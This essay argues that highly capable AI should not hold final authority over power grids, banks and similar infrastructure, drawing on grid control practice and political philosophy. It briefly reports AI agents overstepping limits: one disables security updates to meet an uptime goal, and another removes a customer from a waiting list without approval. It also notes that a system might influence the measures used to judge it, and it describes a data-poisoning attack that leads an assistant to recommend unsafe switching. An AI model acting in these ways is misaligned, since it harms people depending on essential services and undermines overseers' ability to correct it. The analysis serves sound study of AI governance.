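# Should AI Hold Final Authority over Critical Infrastructure?

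## How critical infrastructure is controlled and where AI enters it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. It includes electricity grids, payment networks, telephone and internet lines, waterworks and hospitals. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists the sixteen sectors that the United States recognises, including energy, financial services, communications and the defence industrial base. Government agencies run many of these systems, and private companies own and run many others. The systems also depend on one another. For example, a water company needs electricity for its pumps, and a grid operator needs communications links to monitor its substations.

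Automatic equipment has made some of the decisions in critical infrastructure for decades. Newer software can write, plan and act across many kinds of task, and people disagree about how much power it should have. One question is whether highly capable AI should ever have final authority over a power grid, a clearing house or a weapons system, so that no person or institution could in practice overrule it. Another is whether training a model to behave well is enough protection by itself. Knowing how control decisions are made today makes both questions easier to judge.

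### One decision in a power network

Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and turbines. A mistake in OT can cause physical damage, such as a flooded street or a burned-out transformer. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker makes the correction. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds and others take minutes. Engineers can also leave a process in manual mode, in which people do all the controlling.

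The Purdue model, a common way to describe the whole arrangement, sorts a company's equipment and networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to corporate offices at levels 4 and 5. Consider the decision about whether a high-voltage line should carry power after a branch falls against it and the current surges.

Level 0 includes the substation sensor that registers the surge and the breaker that can cut the line. At level 1, a protective relay, a small computer near the breaker, compares the reading with a threshold in its settings and triggers the breaker. Nobody in the control room has to approve this. Such devices usually have local programming that lets them act, in NIST's words, "without direct instructions from the control center", because people may react too slowly for fast processes and a fault can wreck equipment before anyone has read the alarm.

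The event reaches the control room, at level 2, through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from remote sites and sends commands back. Its server polls the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and picks up urgent alarms between polls. The operator now sees a dead line and heavier loads on neighbouring lines. She can reroute power, ask a generating station to change its output, or close the breaker again once a crew has cleared the branch.

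Level 3 covers supervision of a whole site or region. At this level, a regional control centre can oversee the control room, and engineers can check the historian, a database of past readings, and find that this line has tripped three times since the spring. At levels 4 and 5, managers decide whether to pay for more tree-cutting, rebuild the line or run it at a lower load. If they choose to reduce the load, engineers carry out that decision at a lower level by changing the relay's settings.

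The faster controls in this chain have less authority. The relay acts first, within a fraction of a second, but engineers chose its threshold and can change it or remove the relay. Management acts last and slowest, and it sets the limits for everything below it. The relay therefore has delegated authority, which is permission to decide within limits set by someone else, who can withdraw that permission. Such arrangements are old and mostly uncontroversial, and any argument about AI in infrastructure has to allow for them.

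A small failure in this chain can become a large one. NIST describes a case in which a grid operator loses the microwave links that its SCADA system uses. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may go offline, and a transmission substation may then lose power. The resulting imbalance can set off failures across the grid, and the blackout could affect refineries, water treatment, sewage works and pipelines.

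Operational technology (OT) was once largely separate from other computing. It ran on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols, and outsiders had few ways in. Companies then adopted standard computers and networks so that staff could work remotely and business departments could use operating data. NIST describes one typical layout in which the corporate network has access to every control centre. These connections now also give AI on office systems a route towards physical equipment such as circuit breakers.

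The Purdue model describes industrial plants, so its levels have no exact counterpart in a bank or a military headquarters, but both have something similar. At a bank, for example, a trading system may block an order automatically, a supervisor may lift the block, and the board sets risk limits that apply to both.

### Which AI works at which level

"Artificial intelligence" covers tools that have little in common in practice. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The guidance separates machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data, from the statistical formulas and hand-written control rules that engineers have long used. Large language models are machine-learning systems that respond to requests in ordinary language. Their makers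 usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers, whereas a relay must respond the same way each time to be useful.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, describes the usual agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. A user can give an agent a loosely specified goal, such as minimizing a server's downtime, and leave the steps to the software. Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of the job. The harm an agent can do depends directly on its privileges, meaning the files, accounts and controls its owner has given it access to.

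CISA and its partners set out where each kind of AI fits, or might fit, in the Purdue model.

| Purdue level | What is there | AI in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, breakers and other actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting unusual readings |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained predictive models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
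| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and systems that oversee production | Predictive maintenance, and recommendations to support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate computers and business data | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT and office data to find faults and threats |

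The agencies mostly expect narrow models near the machinery, producing forecasts or classifications. They place language models and agents in the business layers, often working on data that the company has exported from its OT network. The guidance gives a hypothetical example of a narrow model that warns of generator failures thirty days ahead. A poor forecast could lead the company to replace equipment too early, which costs money, but maintenance staff still decide what to do with the warning.

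These placements are examples of established and potential uses, and CISA and its partners describe them only as typical. They also advise limiting active AI control of equipment without a person involved. Language models have already moved closer to the operator than the top levels of an organisation. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, described one of its earlier reports as the first research effort to apply large language models to decision making in the grid control room. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a later tool in this line of work, an AI model that runs on the operator's own premises and helps interpret SCADA alarms. Choi also lists giving operators real-time guidance and automating repetitive tasks among the roles for AI in the control room.

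It is harder to establish how much of this is in daily use. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal where people from the California grid operator, a national laboratory and OATI, a software company, discussed field experience with generative and agentic AI. OATI has an interest in the market it describes. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors make a broader claim, that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The guidance describes a general trend but does not establish how often an agent can operate equipment directly.

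A language model can affect equipment without any such access. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of security risks from advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical transmission company that buys an AI assistant to help staff sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and advice from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms carries it out. Other tools then reuse the same bad information, which delays the repair. A regulator would learn little about the assistant's influence from its place in the Purdue model, because it only gave advice and a person acted on it.

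Alignment is the degree to which a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users legitimately intend. Unlike the threat in that case, misalignment can occur without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. This meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a real but much smaller instance, in which an agent completed a user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The same kind of shortcut in a substation could leave a town without power.

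### The case in six premises

Few people object to a relay that trips a breaker or a model that predicts when a bearing will wear out. But people disagree about whether AI should hold final authority, meaning the power to set the limits these systems work within, overrule their decisions and remove them.

1. Capability gives no right to decide. Capability is how well a system can carry out tasks. Authority is the recognised standing to make decisions that others must treat as binding.
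2. Final authority is distinct from delegated action, and institutions can tell the two apart in practice. Final, or ultimate, authority is decision power that no other body can in practice review, override or withdraw.
3. Alignment cannot yet be the only safeguard. Critical systems also need independent safeguards, which are protections that still work when the AI system they guard against has failed.
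4. People can keep effective control. They must understand a decision, have time to judge it and be able to stop it.
5. Concentrating decisions raises the worst possible loss. If many utilities or banks rely on one model, a single flaw can cause a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason.
6. The gains from handover do not outweigh these dangers. A handover is the deliberate or gradual transfer of final decisions from human institutions to AI systems.

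Therefore, highly capable AI should not hold ultimate authority over critical infrastructure.

The conclusion permits AI at every Purdue level, including fast automatic action near the equipment, provided that a human institution can in practice review what the system does and revoke its authority. Without a workable distinction between final authority and delegated action, the conclusion would either prohibit even protective relays or set no limits at all.

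The premises also differ in how much they support the conclusion. Someone could accept that capability confers no right to decide and still favour a handover because it would lead to fewer blackouts and deaths. The claim about alignment includes the word "yet", so the conclusion depends partly on the state of training and testing methods and could weaken as they improve. The claim about effective control concerns feasibility, since leaving operators formally in charge protects nobody if they cannot follow what a system is doing. The final comparison requires an honest estimate of how badly people run these systems now, because losing power harms a town equally whether a person or a program made the mistake.

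In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) defend a strict version of the conclusion. Under their version, AI would have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as energy controls and weapons, and no power to expand its own permissions or capacity without outside approval. Opponents think that a sufficiently capable and well-tested system would make better final decisions than the officials and operators it replaced, and that requiring human approval would itself cause deaths and cost money.

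## Does greater intelligence give a right to decide?

The case against giving AI final authority starts from the premise that capability gives no right to decide. In some settings this is obvious, since being the best chess player in town gives no one the right to set local taxes. But people routinely defer to experts and often think they ought to. An airline passenger who ignores the crew's order to evacuate acts wrongly as well as foolishly. Philosophers have long argued, mostly without AI in mind, about when knowing better entitles someone to other people's obedience.

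Two cases help to test their arguments. In the first, which is imaginary, an AI system dispatches power for a regional grid. It decides which lines carry electricity, which generators run and which districts lose their supply in a shortage, and it has never been wrong in ten years. The second is an independent central bank. Its officials set interest rates for a whole country, though voters did not elect them and few voters could check their models. But the legislature can overrule the bank by changing the law that governs it.

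### Capability, power and authority

A model may predict line failures better than any engineer, but it has no power over anyone if it runs on a laboratory computer and nobody reads its output. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes "power over" as a relation in which one agent can significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs or desires. He measures it by degree (how substantial the effects are), scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and concentration (how many people one agent can affect). The dispatcher AI's power is high in degree, since a blackout can kill a patient who depends on a ventilator at home, and concentrated, since one system serves a whole region. Its scope is fairly narrow. A central bank's power has wider scope, since it affects mortgages, wages and savings, but it seldom threatens anyone's life directly.

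In Lazar's account, a system's owners hold the power if it only applies rules that they set and control. The system itself very likely holds power if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is outside any other agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious to meet these conditions.

An intruder who breaks into a control room and opens the breakers has great power over a city but no authority. People easily confuse two kinds of authority. Expert authority, such as a structural engineer's, gives others a reason to believe something, while practical authority gives them a reason to obey. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, defines practical authority as the power to impose duties on another person at will, so that she must do what the authority says because the authority says it. In at least some cases, the duty holds even when the order is mistaken.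 If a grid dispatcher tells a power station to cut its output by 50 megawatts, the staff must do so even if they think 40 would be enough. If a consultant recommended the same cut, they would have reason to consider it but no duty to make it.

Himma (2026), in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, also uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between de facto and legitimate authority. De facto authority comes from social facts, such as an organisation's rule that staff follow a certain person's orders. Legitimate authority is authority that someone can justify. A power company could already give an AI de facto authority by telling its operators to do whatever the AI recommends. The dispute is whether the AI's superior performance could make that authority legitimate.

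### The expert/boss fallacy

The political philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known argument that it could not. His target is epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out the argument for epistocracy in steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
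4. Therefore the elite should rule.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that political decisions can be better or worse, and that people differ in how well they can tell which is which. He denies that anything follows about who should rule, and asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" His argument does not rely on denying, as many democrats do, that political questions have true answers or that only a few people know them.

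Applied to the grid, the argument is that some dispatching decisions are better than others, the AI identifies them more reliably than anyone else, and so the AI should have the final say. The first two claims are hard to dispute if the AI has never been wrong, because whether the lights stayed on is a matter of fact. The argument then depends on whether knowing best gives the AI a right to decide, and everyday cases make that look doubtful. For example, a nutritionist who knows exactly what her neighbour ought to eat still has no right to force him to eat it.

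Consent often gives experts authority that their expertise alone does not, as when a patient agrees to an operation. Estlund points out that most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs some other basis. The same is largely true of a household and the operator of the only grid in its region.

Estlund's own ground for rejecting epistocracy is more contentious. According to Viehoff, Estlund holds that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all qualified (roughly, all reasonable) points of view, and that claims about who is an expert usually fail this test. Critics doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. The test also seems weaker against a machine with a public record, since reasonable people who disagree about which politician is wise could still agree that there has been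 no blackout for ten years. These doubts do not affect the logical point that being right gives no one authority without a further premise connecting the two, but that point does not rule out such a premise.

One way to avoid Estlund's objection is to argue that the people now in charge are incompetent. The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan as saying that his case for epistocracy rests on an "anti-authority tenet" and does not assume that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Brennan as arguing that voters' demonstrated incompetence justifies restricting political participation. Applied to a control room, the argument would be that tired and badly trained operators have no right to put a city's power supply at risk. That seems correct, but it shows only that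 those operators should be replaced, whether by an AI, by better operators, or by better operators who take advice from an AI.

### Authority as a service

Raz offers a more direct link between being right and being boss. On his "service conception", authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its main parts:

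- Normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- Dependence thesis: A's directives should be based on reasons that already apply to B and bear on what she should do.
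- Pre-emption thesis: A's directive replaces the reasons that A was supposed to weigh. B does not add it to the pile and weigh everything again.

Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting correctly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would presumably fail it. He also requires that the people subject to an authority be able to know that it meets these conditions.

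Placani illustrates pre-emption with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina after considering the fun and the risk of accidents. A member who obeys the rule only when her own view of the fun and the risk agrees with it is not treating the board as an authority, since the rule then makes no difference to what she does.

The dispatcher AI could plausibly meet all of these conditions. Grid operators already have reason to keep hospitals supplied, prevent damage to transformers and restore power quickly. If they do this more reliably by obeying the AI than by using their own judgment, the AI satisfies the normal justification thesis. If its decisions rest on those reasons rather than, say, its vendor's profits, it also satisfies the dependence thesis. Few people care about personally choosing which breaker opens. Pre-emption makes practical sense too. If the AI has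 already accounted for an approaching storm and an operator changes its plan because of the storm, she counts the storm twice and may well make the plan worse.

A central bank fits the theory about as well. Citizens have reason to want stable prices, but elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Citizens may therefore get more of what they want if they leave interest rates to the bank.

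Raz's account therefore seriously challenges the claim that capability gives no right to decide. Rost, who is critical of AI in government, calls it the most promising path to legitimacy for such systems. But the authority it supports is piecemeal because, as Viehoff points out, expertise is relative to particular people and issues. An AI that balances loads better than the operators would have a claim to be obeyed on load balancing, but not on whether the region should close its coal plants.

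### Objections and replies

Another philosopher, Stephen Darwall, thinks Raz has confused authority with good advice. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) recounts his example of a financial expert who tells you how to save for retirement. You might do best by following her instructions exactly, and even by treating them as orders. She still has no authority over you, and if you spend the money instead, you have not disobeyed her. Darwall concludes that authority has to come from a relationship in which people are accountable to one another, and that expertise is the wrong basis for it.

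Raz conceded part of this, replying that expertise counts towards practical authority only when it is combined with other considerations, such as a need for coordination. Peter builds on this reply, though she defends only the claim in Raz's theory that expertise can be a ground of authority. She borrows David Enoch's idea of "triggering" a reason. A driver always has a reason to stop if a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, and the pedestrian triggers it by stepping out. Similarly, drivers always have a reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, but they cannot act on it until somebody announces which side. The announcement changes what they ought to do, whereas you learn from the financial expert's advice only what you ought to have been doing anyway.

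Power grids pose many coordination problems. If two neighbouring control rooms both reroute power to relieve the same overloaded line, they may overload another one, so both have reason to follow a single dispatcher. If that dispatcher were an AI, its instructions could bind them for that reason. But so could the instructions of a moderately competent human dispatcher, provided both control rooms followed her. The need for coordination explains why somebody must be in charge. Superior skill is a reason to choose one candidate over another, but it does not give that candidate a right to the job.

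Peter also thinks that expertise soon reaches its limits in politics. Issues such as climate policy and abortion involve facts and values that are hard to establish, and experts' claims about them are open to reasonable dispute. Governments must still be able to make legitimate decisions in such cases, so expertise cannot be necessary for authority. She agrees with Darwall that people can hold one another accountable to a procedure they have accepted, much as two people in a dispute can agree on an arbitrator without knowing which of them is right.

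#### Obeying, or listening very carefully

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, accepts that experts know better but asks why anyone should obey them. His example is a doctor who advises a patient to eat more fruit and vegetables. The patient can give this advice great weight, get nearly all the benefit and keep the freedom to judge for herself. Himma generalizes that if you can get the benefits of someone's directives by giving them great weight, self-interest gives you no reason to let them replace your own judgment. On this view, control room operators should usually treat an AI as a very good adviser.

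Himma allows exceptions, and the perfect dispatcher seems to be one. If someone knows that an authority is infallible about her interests and always sincere, she may be justified in letting its directives replace her own judgment, however competent she is. She may also be justified if an expert knows so much more than she does that second-guessing the expert would greatly increase the risk of a disastrous mistake.

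A system that has never been wrong can still make mistakes. Even if the next ten years resemble the last ten, a decade without an error is statistically compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about three errors a decade. The next ten years may also bring weather, equipment or attacks that the system has never met. Peter makes a related point with the example of a flight attendant who panics and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone out of the plane. The instructions were right, but the attendant lacked the ability that legitimate authority requires. A clean record is good evidence of that ability, but it does not prove that the ability will last.

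Himma's exception also concerns a person's own interests. It could justify an operator in deferring to the AI for her own sake, but it does not explain why a family should accept the AI's decision to cut power to their district.

#### Recognising the expert

Viehoff starts from the purpose of obeying an expert, which is to make up for one's own unreliability. The policy works only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they can work out the right answer themselves. He calls this the identifiability condition, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose an engineer working alone makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time, a sound AI system 98 per cent and a faulty one 50 per cent. If she can pick the sound system only 80 per cent of the time, then by obeying the system she picks she will be right

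0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.884

or about 88 per cent of the time. She would do better to trust herself. With these figures, obedience pays only if she picks correctly more than about 83 per cent of the time.

Political authority must also meet a convergence condition, which requires that most members of the community have reason to obey the same expert. Viehoff doubts that a society whose members disagree about values meets this condition. People who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, so they can agree on who is a good shoemaker. But people can assess someone's past moral decisions only by using their own moral views, so people with different views will pick different experts.

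This objection applies to only part of the dispatcher's work. Keeping the grid's frequency stable is like making shoes in that anyone can check the result, in this case by reading a meter. Choosing whether a hospital, a water plant or a chemical works should lose power first requires a judgment about whose losses matter most, and a perfect technical record is little evidence of good judgment about that. Viehoff sets aside experts who serve a goal that citizens have already chosen. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease, he says, the government's chief scientist may have authority over how they should do it. An AI could have the same kind of authority over how to keep the grid running, while an elected body decided the order in which districts lose power.

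People might also agree to obey whoever carries some mark, without judging the expertise behind it, as children obey their parents. Viehoff thinks this is dangerous in politics, because people who want the benefits of office will acquire the mark without the expertise, and those who obey will have no way of noticing. Similarly, a power grid operator might obey "the certified system" for years while software updates gradually make it worse. A regulator with the power to withdraw the certificate could step in, but no regulator would have that power if the AI had final authority.

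Viehoff separates the duty to obey experts from the practice of appointing them to office, a distinction that explains central banks rather well. A bank governor's authority comes from the law that created her post. If the government appoints a mediocre economist over a brilliant one, the mediocre one still sets interest rates. Experts have no right to the office either, since it is unclear why anyone should reward knowledge with power rather than a prize. But those who choose have some reason to prefer the more reliable candidate. Central banks therefore show that a society can use expertise in a powerful office, but not that the office's power comes from expertise.

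#### Knowing that the conditions hold

Placani raises three doubts based on Raz's own requirement that subjects be able to know that an authority is legitimate. The weakest seems to be that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, not a reason to believe that it is. For Raz, an authority is normally legitimate because it meets the conditions, so a person who reliably believes that it meets them usually has nothing more to find out about its legitimacy.

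Another doubt about the independence condition is that people may have no way to compare the value of acting correctly with the value of deciding for themselves. A town's residents might want to choose for themselves whether the school or the swimming pool closes during a shortage, even if they would choose worse than the AI. Raz admitted that in such cases it may be undetermined whether anyone is subject to the authority.

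Placani's remaining doubt, the most serious for AI, is that Raz never fully explains what "right reason" is, so people who want to test whether an authority improves their conformity to it may not know what they are measuring. Pre-emption makes the problem worse, because people who have stopped weighing the reasons themselves can no longer check whether the authority still weighs them better. For example, control room staff who have obeyed an AI for ten years have no recent record of what they would have done themselves.

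Rost develops this worry for systems far more capable than people. To judge such a system's record, citizens need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, but its decisions may change the world so much that nobody can make the comparison. The system could also anticipate and influence the measurements people use to judge it. Rost notes that central banks also change the economy they operate in, yet people routinely evaluate them. Legislators have staff economists who can see whether inflation is on target. People can probably evaluate the dispatcher AI too, since engineers can replay a day's events in a simulator and check for a safer option. They would lose that ability if its plans became so intricate that only another AI could assess them.

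### Benevolent rulers

The political theorist Robert Dahl made the best-known modern case against "guardianship", or rule by a class with superior knowledge. Rost summarises Dahl as arguing that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone can realistically have, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the required competence. This is a powerful argument against human guardians. A superintelligent system might one day have enough knowledge, and Rost concludes that the case against guardianship would then have to rest on something other than human limitations. The system would still need virtue, which for an AI is largely a question of alignment.

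Under Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, even a ruler without limitations can dominate people. As Rost explains, a person is dominated if someone else has the capacity to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never use it. The classic example is a slave with a kind master, who is not free even if he is never whipped. State power avoids domination only when citizens have an equal share of control over those who wield it. A dispatcher AI that nobody could overrule would therefore dominate every household in the region, even if it served them perfectly. It would threaten their freedom much less if the regulator could replace it within a week.

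Domination may be a harm, as Pettit's theory holds, but it can be worth accepting, since a patient on a ventilator would rather be dominated than die. Lazar takes this position about power in general. He thinks the good that power does might override the objections from freedom and equality, but that power fully answers them only if it serves justified ends, follows proper procedures, and is held by people entitled to use it. His example is the contact-tracing software that Google and Apple designed for phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their design protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing, so the companies decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health. Lazar argues that this decision belonged to public health authorities, even if the companies weighed the two correctly. He draws the same lesson for attempts to "align" language models, since a model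 with good aims meets only the requirement about ends.

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru that proposes laws people generally agree are far superior to those of their politicians. The politicians start to copy its proposals, and eventually a referendum hands all lawmaking over to it. Slater thinks the community has still lost something, because it no longer authorises its own laws. He compares it to an employer who lets an assistant make important decisions. The assistant wrongs nobody by making them, but the employer has not made them, even if she would have chosen the same. This loss is greater for some decisions than others. Many communities would feel it if an AI made the rule about whose heating goes off in January, but few would if it chose the setting of a relay. Slater would let an AI draft policy if the community could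 authorise the result, perhaps by a vote, but he adds that people cannot authorise a decision that nobody can explain to them.

### Rost's six tests

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combines many of these ideas into one framework. He applies it to a "bounded superintelligent authority", a system far more capable than any human institution across many areas of government. The system has a limited legal mandate, and human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its role. It at least tries to do its job, so any remaining failures are not the result of a hostile machine.

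| Dimension | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement meet a defensible standard of legitimate authority? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what the system does, demand reasons and impose sanctions? | Failure that depends on current technical limits |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it, restrict it or shut it down? | Failure that depends on current technical limits, though this is contested |
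| Non-domination | Can the people it governs effectively contest and control it? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Institutional resilience | Does the wider system survive if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might repair |

For Rost, a structural failure is one that comes from the gap in capability itself and would appear in any version of the arrangement. On subsidiarity, he expects the system's mandate to keep growing, because legislatures would give it more work as it performs well, crises would push it past its limits, and the boundaries between policy areas are already vague. He thinks courts or other independent reviewers could enforce those boundaries. On resilience, a single system is a single point of failure, so he suggests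 using several systems that check one another. Neither repair is easy, because reviewers must be able to tell when the system has crossed a boundary, and several systems help little if they share a flaw.

Rost considers the failures of legitimacy and non-domination worse because political theory has no account of what would count as a public justification if the public could not follow it, or of how people could contest decisions made by something that far outperforms them. On legitimacy, he distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. If a system is opaque, people cannot see its reasoning because they lack the right tools, which research may provide. If it is incomprehensible, they could see every step and still not follow it. Rost admits that if the problem turns out to be only opacity, the legitimacy failure becomes a technical one.

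His most useful observation is that the checks on a central bank all depend on overseers who can judge its performance. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, it still has to testify before the legislature, and politicians can still replace its leaders, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. But once an AI system is so far ahead that nobody can judge it, testimony, sanctions and appeals lose their value together.

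Rost's scoring rule is harder to accept. He considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one of the six dimensions. Yet he concedes that real unelected institutions do not fully satisfy all six, and his own examples show this. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law belongs at national level, but the Commission may go ahead anyway. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up a Financial Stability Board without enforcement powers. If any shortfall counts as failure, most of the institutions that Rost uses as a baseline fail too. He could count only serious shortfalls, but he does not say how serious they must be. The rule also does not compare a proposal with the other arrangements available to a community, which has to choose among them. A grid run by exhausted people with old equipment, for example, may also do badly on resilience.

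A better rule would let strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, except that nothing could make up for a lack of corrigibility. If a legislature can still change a central bank's mandate, it can later correct poor transparency or a remit that has grown too broad. If nobody can take the power back, every other fault becomes permanent, including those no one has noticed yet. By this standard, the dispatcher AI could reasonably run the grid from day to day on the strength of its record, as long as the regulator could in practice replace it. That record would give the regulator no reason to give up its power to replace the AI, because it would need that power the first time the AI was wrong.

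## What counts as ultimate authority

On an ordinary day, a dispatcher AI that the regulator could replace within a week would look much the same as one that nobody could replace. Both would open and close the same breakers, and the operators might have little to do in either case. The two systems differ in what people could do about a decision they disliked. To tell whether a system has ultimate authority, one has to examine the people and institutions around it as well as its actions.

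### From advice to final decisions

An AI system's authority over a power grid can grow in four steps.

| Step | Who decides | Example during a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person, who may use or ignore the system's output | The AI lists three ways to relieve an overloaded line |
| Action after approval | A person, who accepts or rejects each proposed action | The AI prepares switching commands and waits for an operator to release them |
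| Action within revocable limits | The system, inside limits that people set and can change | The AI switches lines itself but cannot touch a hospital's supply |
| Ultimate authority | The system, and nobody can in practice reverse its decisions or take its power away | The AI chooses which districts lose power, and no operator, company or regulator can stop it |

Existing scales of autonomy tend to stop short of ultimate authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI agents in finance into five tiers by what the agent does and who takes over when it cannot continue. At the lowest tier, T0, a tool drafts a summary that an analyst publishes under her own name. At T2, an agent fills in a loan application but pauses for approval before each change to the bank's records. At the highest tier, T4, software approves or declines card payments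 within milliseconds, but only within preset rules. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ends its scale with an agent that plans and carries out every task while the user watches the logs, but even this agent has an emergency off switch.

A more capable system does not necessarily have more authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) separately rates what an agent can do and what its owner allows it to do. The capability rating informs the permission rating but does not determine it. For example, a bank could restrict a highly capable agent to drafting memos.

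Official permission also does not determine what a system can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a system's capability from its access, which is its means of affecting the world outside it. A model with the passwords to a control system can do much more harm than an identical copy in an isolated test environment, so taking away the passwords reduces the danger without changing the model.

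An AI system can also have more access than its owner has authorized it to use. A maintenance agent might have an account that can open breakers even though its instructions allow it only to read data. A system's place on the scale should therefore depend on what it can do as well as what its owner permits.

### Four tests

Four things help place a system on the scale: the scope of its decisions, whether people can reverse them, whether people can revoke its authority, and whether it can widen its own mandate.

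Scope is the range of decisions that the system can make without asking anyone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls this range a "delegation envelope". The system may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing outside it. Institutions already delegate this way when they approve rules instead of individual actions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, which has no constraints, from conditional delegation, which holds only in specified circumstances. For example, a dispatcher AI might have permission to reroute power across a regional border only after officials declare an emergency.

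A group of agents can have a wider scope than any of its members. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and another submits it. Together they can make a payment that none of them could make alone. Scope can also drift as work proceeds, which is why *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls for rules that maintain an agent's limits as its workflow changes.

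Reversibility concerns individual decisions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for undoing an agent's action exactly:

- Someone must have a full record of how things were before.
- Whoever has to undo the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change.

A switching action on a grid can meet the first two requirements and still have permanent effects. Operators can close a breaker again in seconds, but that won't revive a patient who died when the power cut stopped a ventilator. Restoring the old state can also cause new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but erased what someone else had added since. On a grid, an operator who restores the morning's switching plan at noon might send current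 through a line that a crew has since started repairing.

People also disagree about what counts as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible when no compensation exists or the cost of compensation is prohibitive, so people can still disagree about what is prohibitive. Waghmare and Sufi rated software tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Sufi then reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with AI assistance, agreeing with 75 and choosing a more cautious rating for 67. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might observe an action and who could repair it.

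Authority is revocable if the permission to decide can be withdrawn, even when the decisions themselves cannot be reversed. A bank clerk who releases wire transfers makes irreversible decisions every day, but the bank can remove her access tonight. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses software that acts inside people's online accounts, says that revocation should cancel the software's active credentials and stop any pending actions. Without effective revocation, the paper argues, the arrangement would begin to resemble a transfer of the account.

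An off switch makes an AI's authority revocable only if people can bear the consequences of using it. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene in practice. People need to locate the dangerous process, observe what it is doing, have the authority to act, and isolate the parts involved. The other two factors are how heavily essential services depend on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. For example, control room operators might have a working off switch but be unable to use it because doing so would black out the city.

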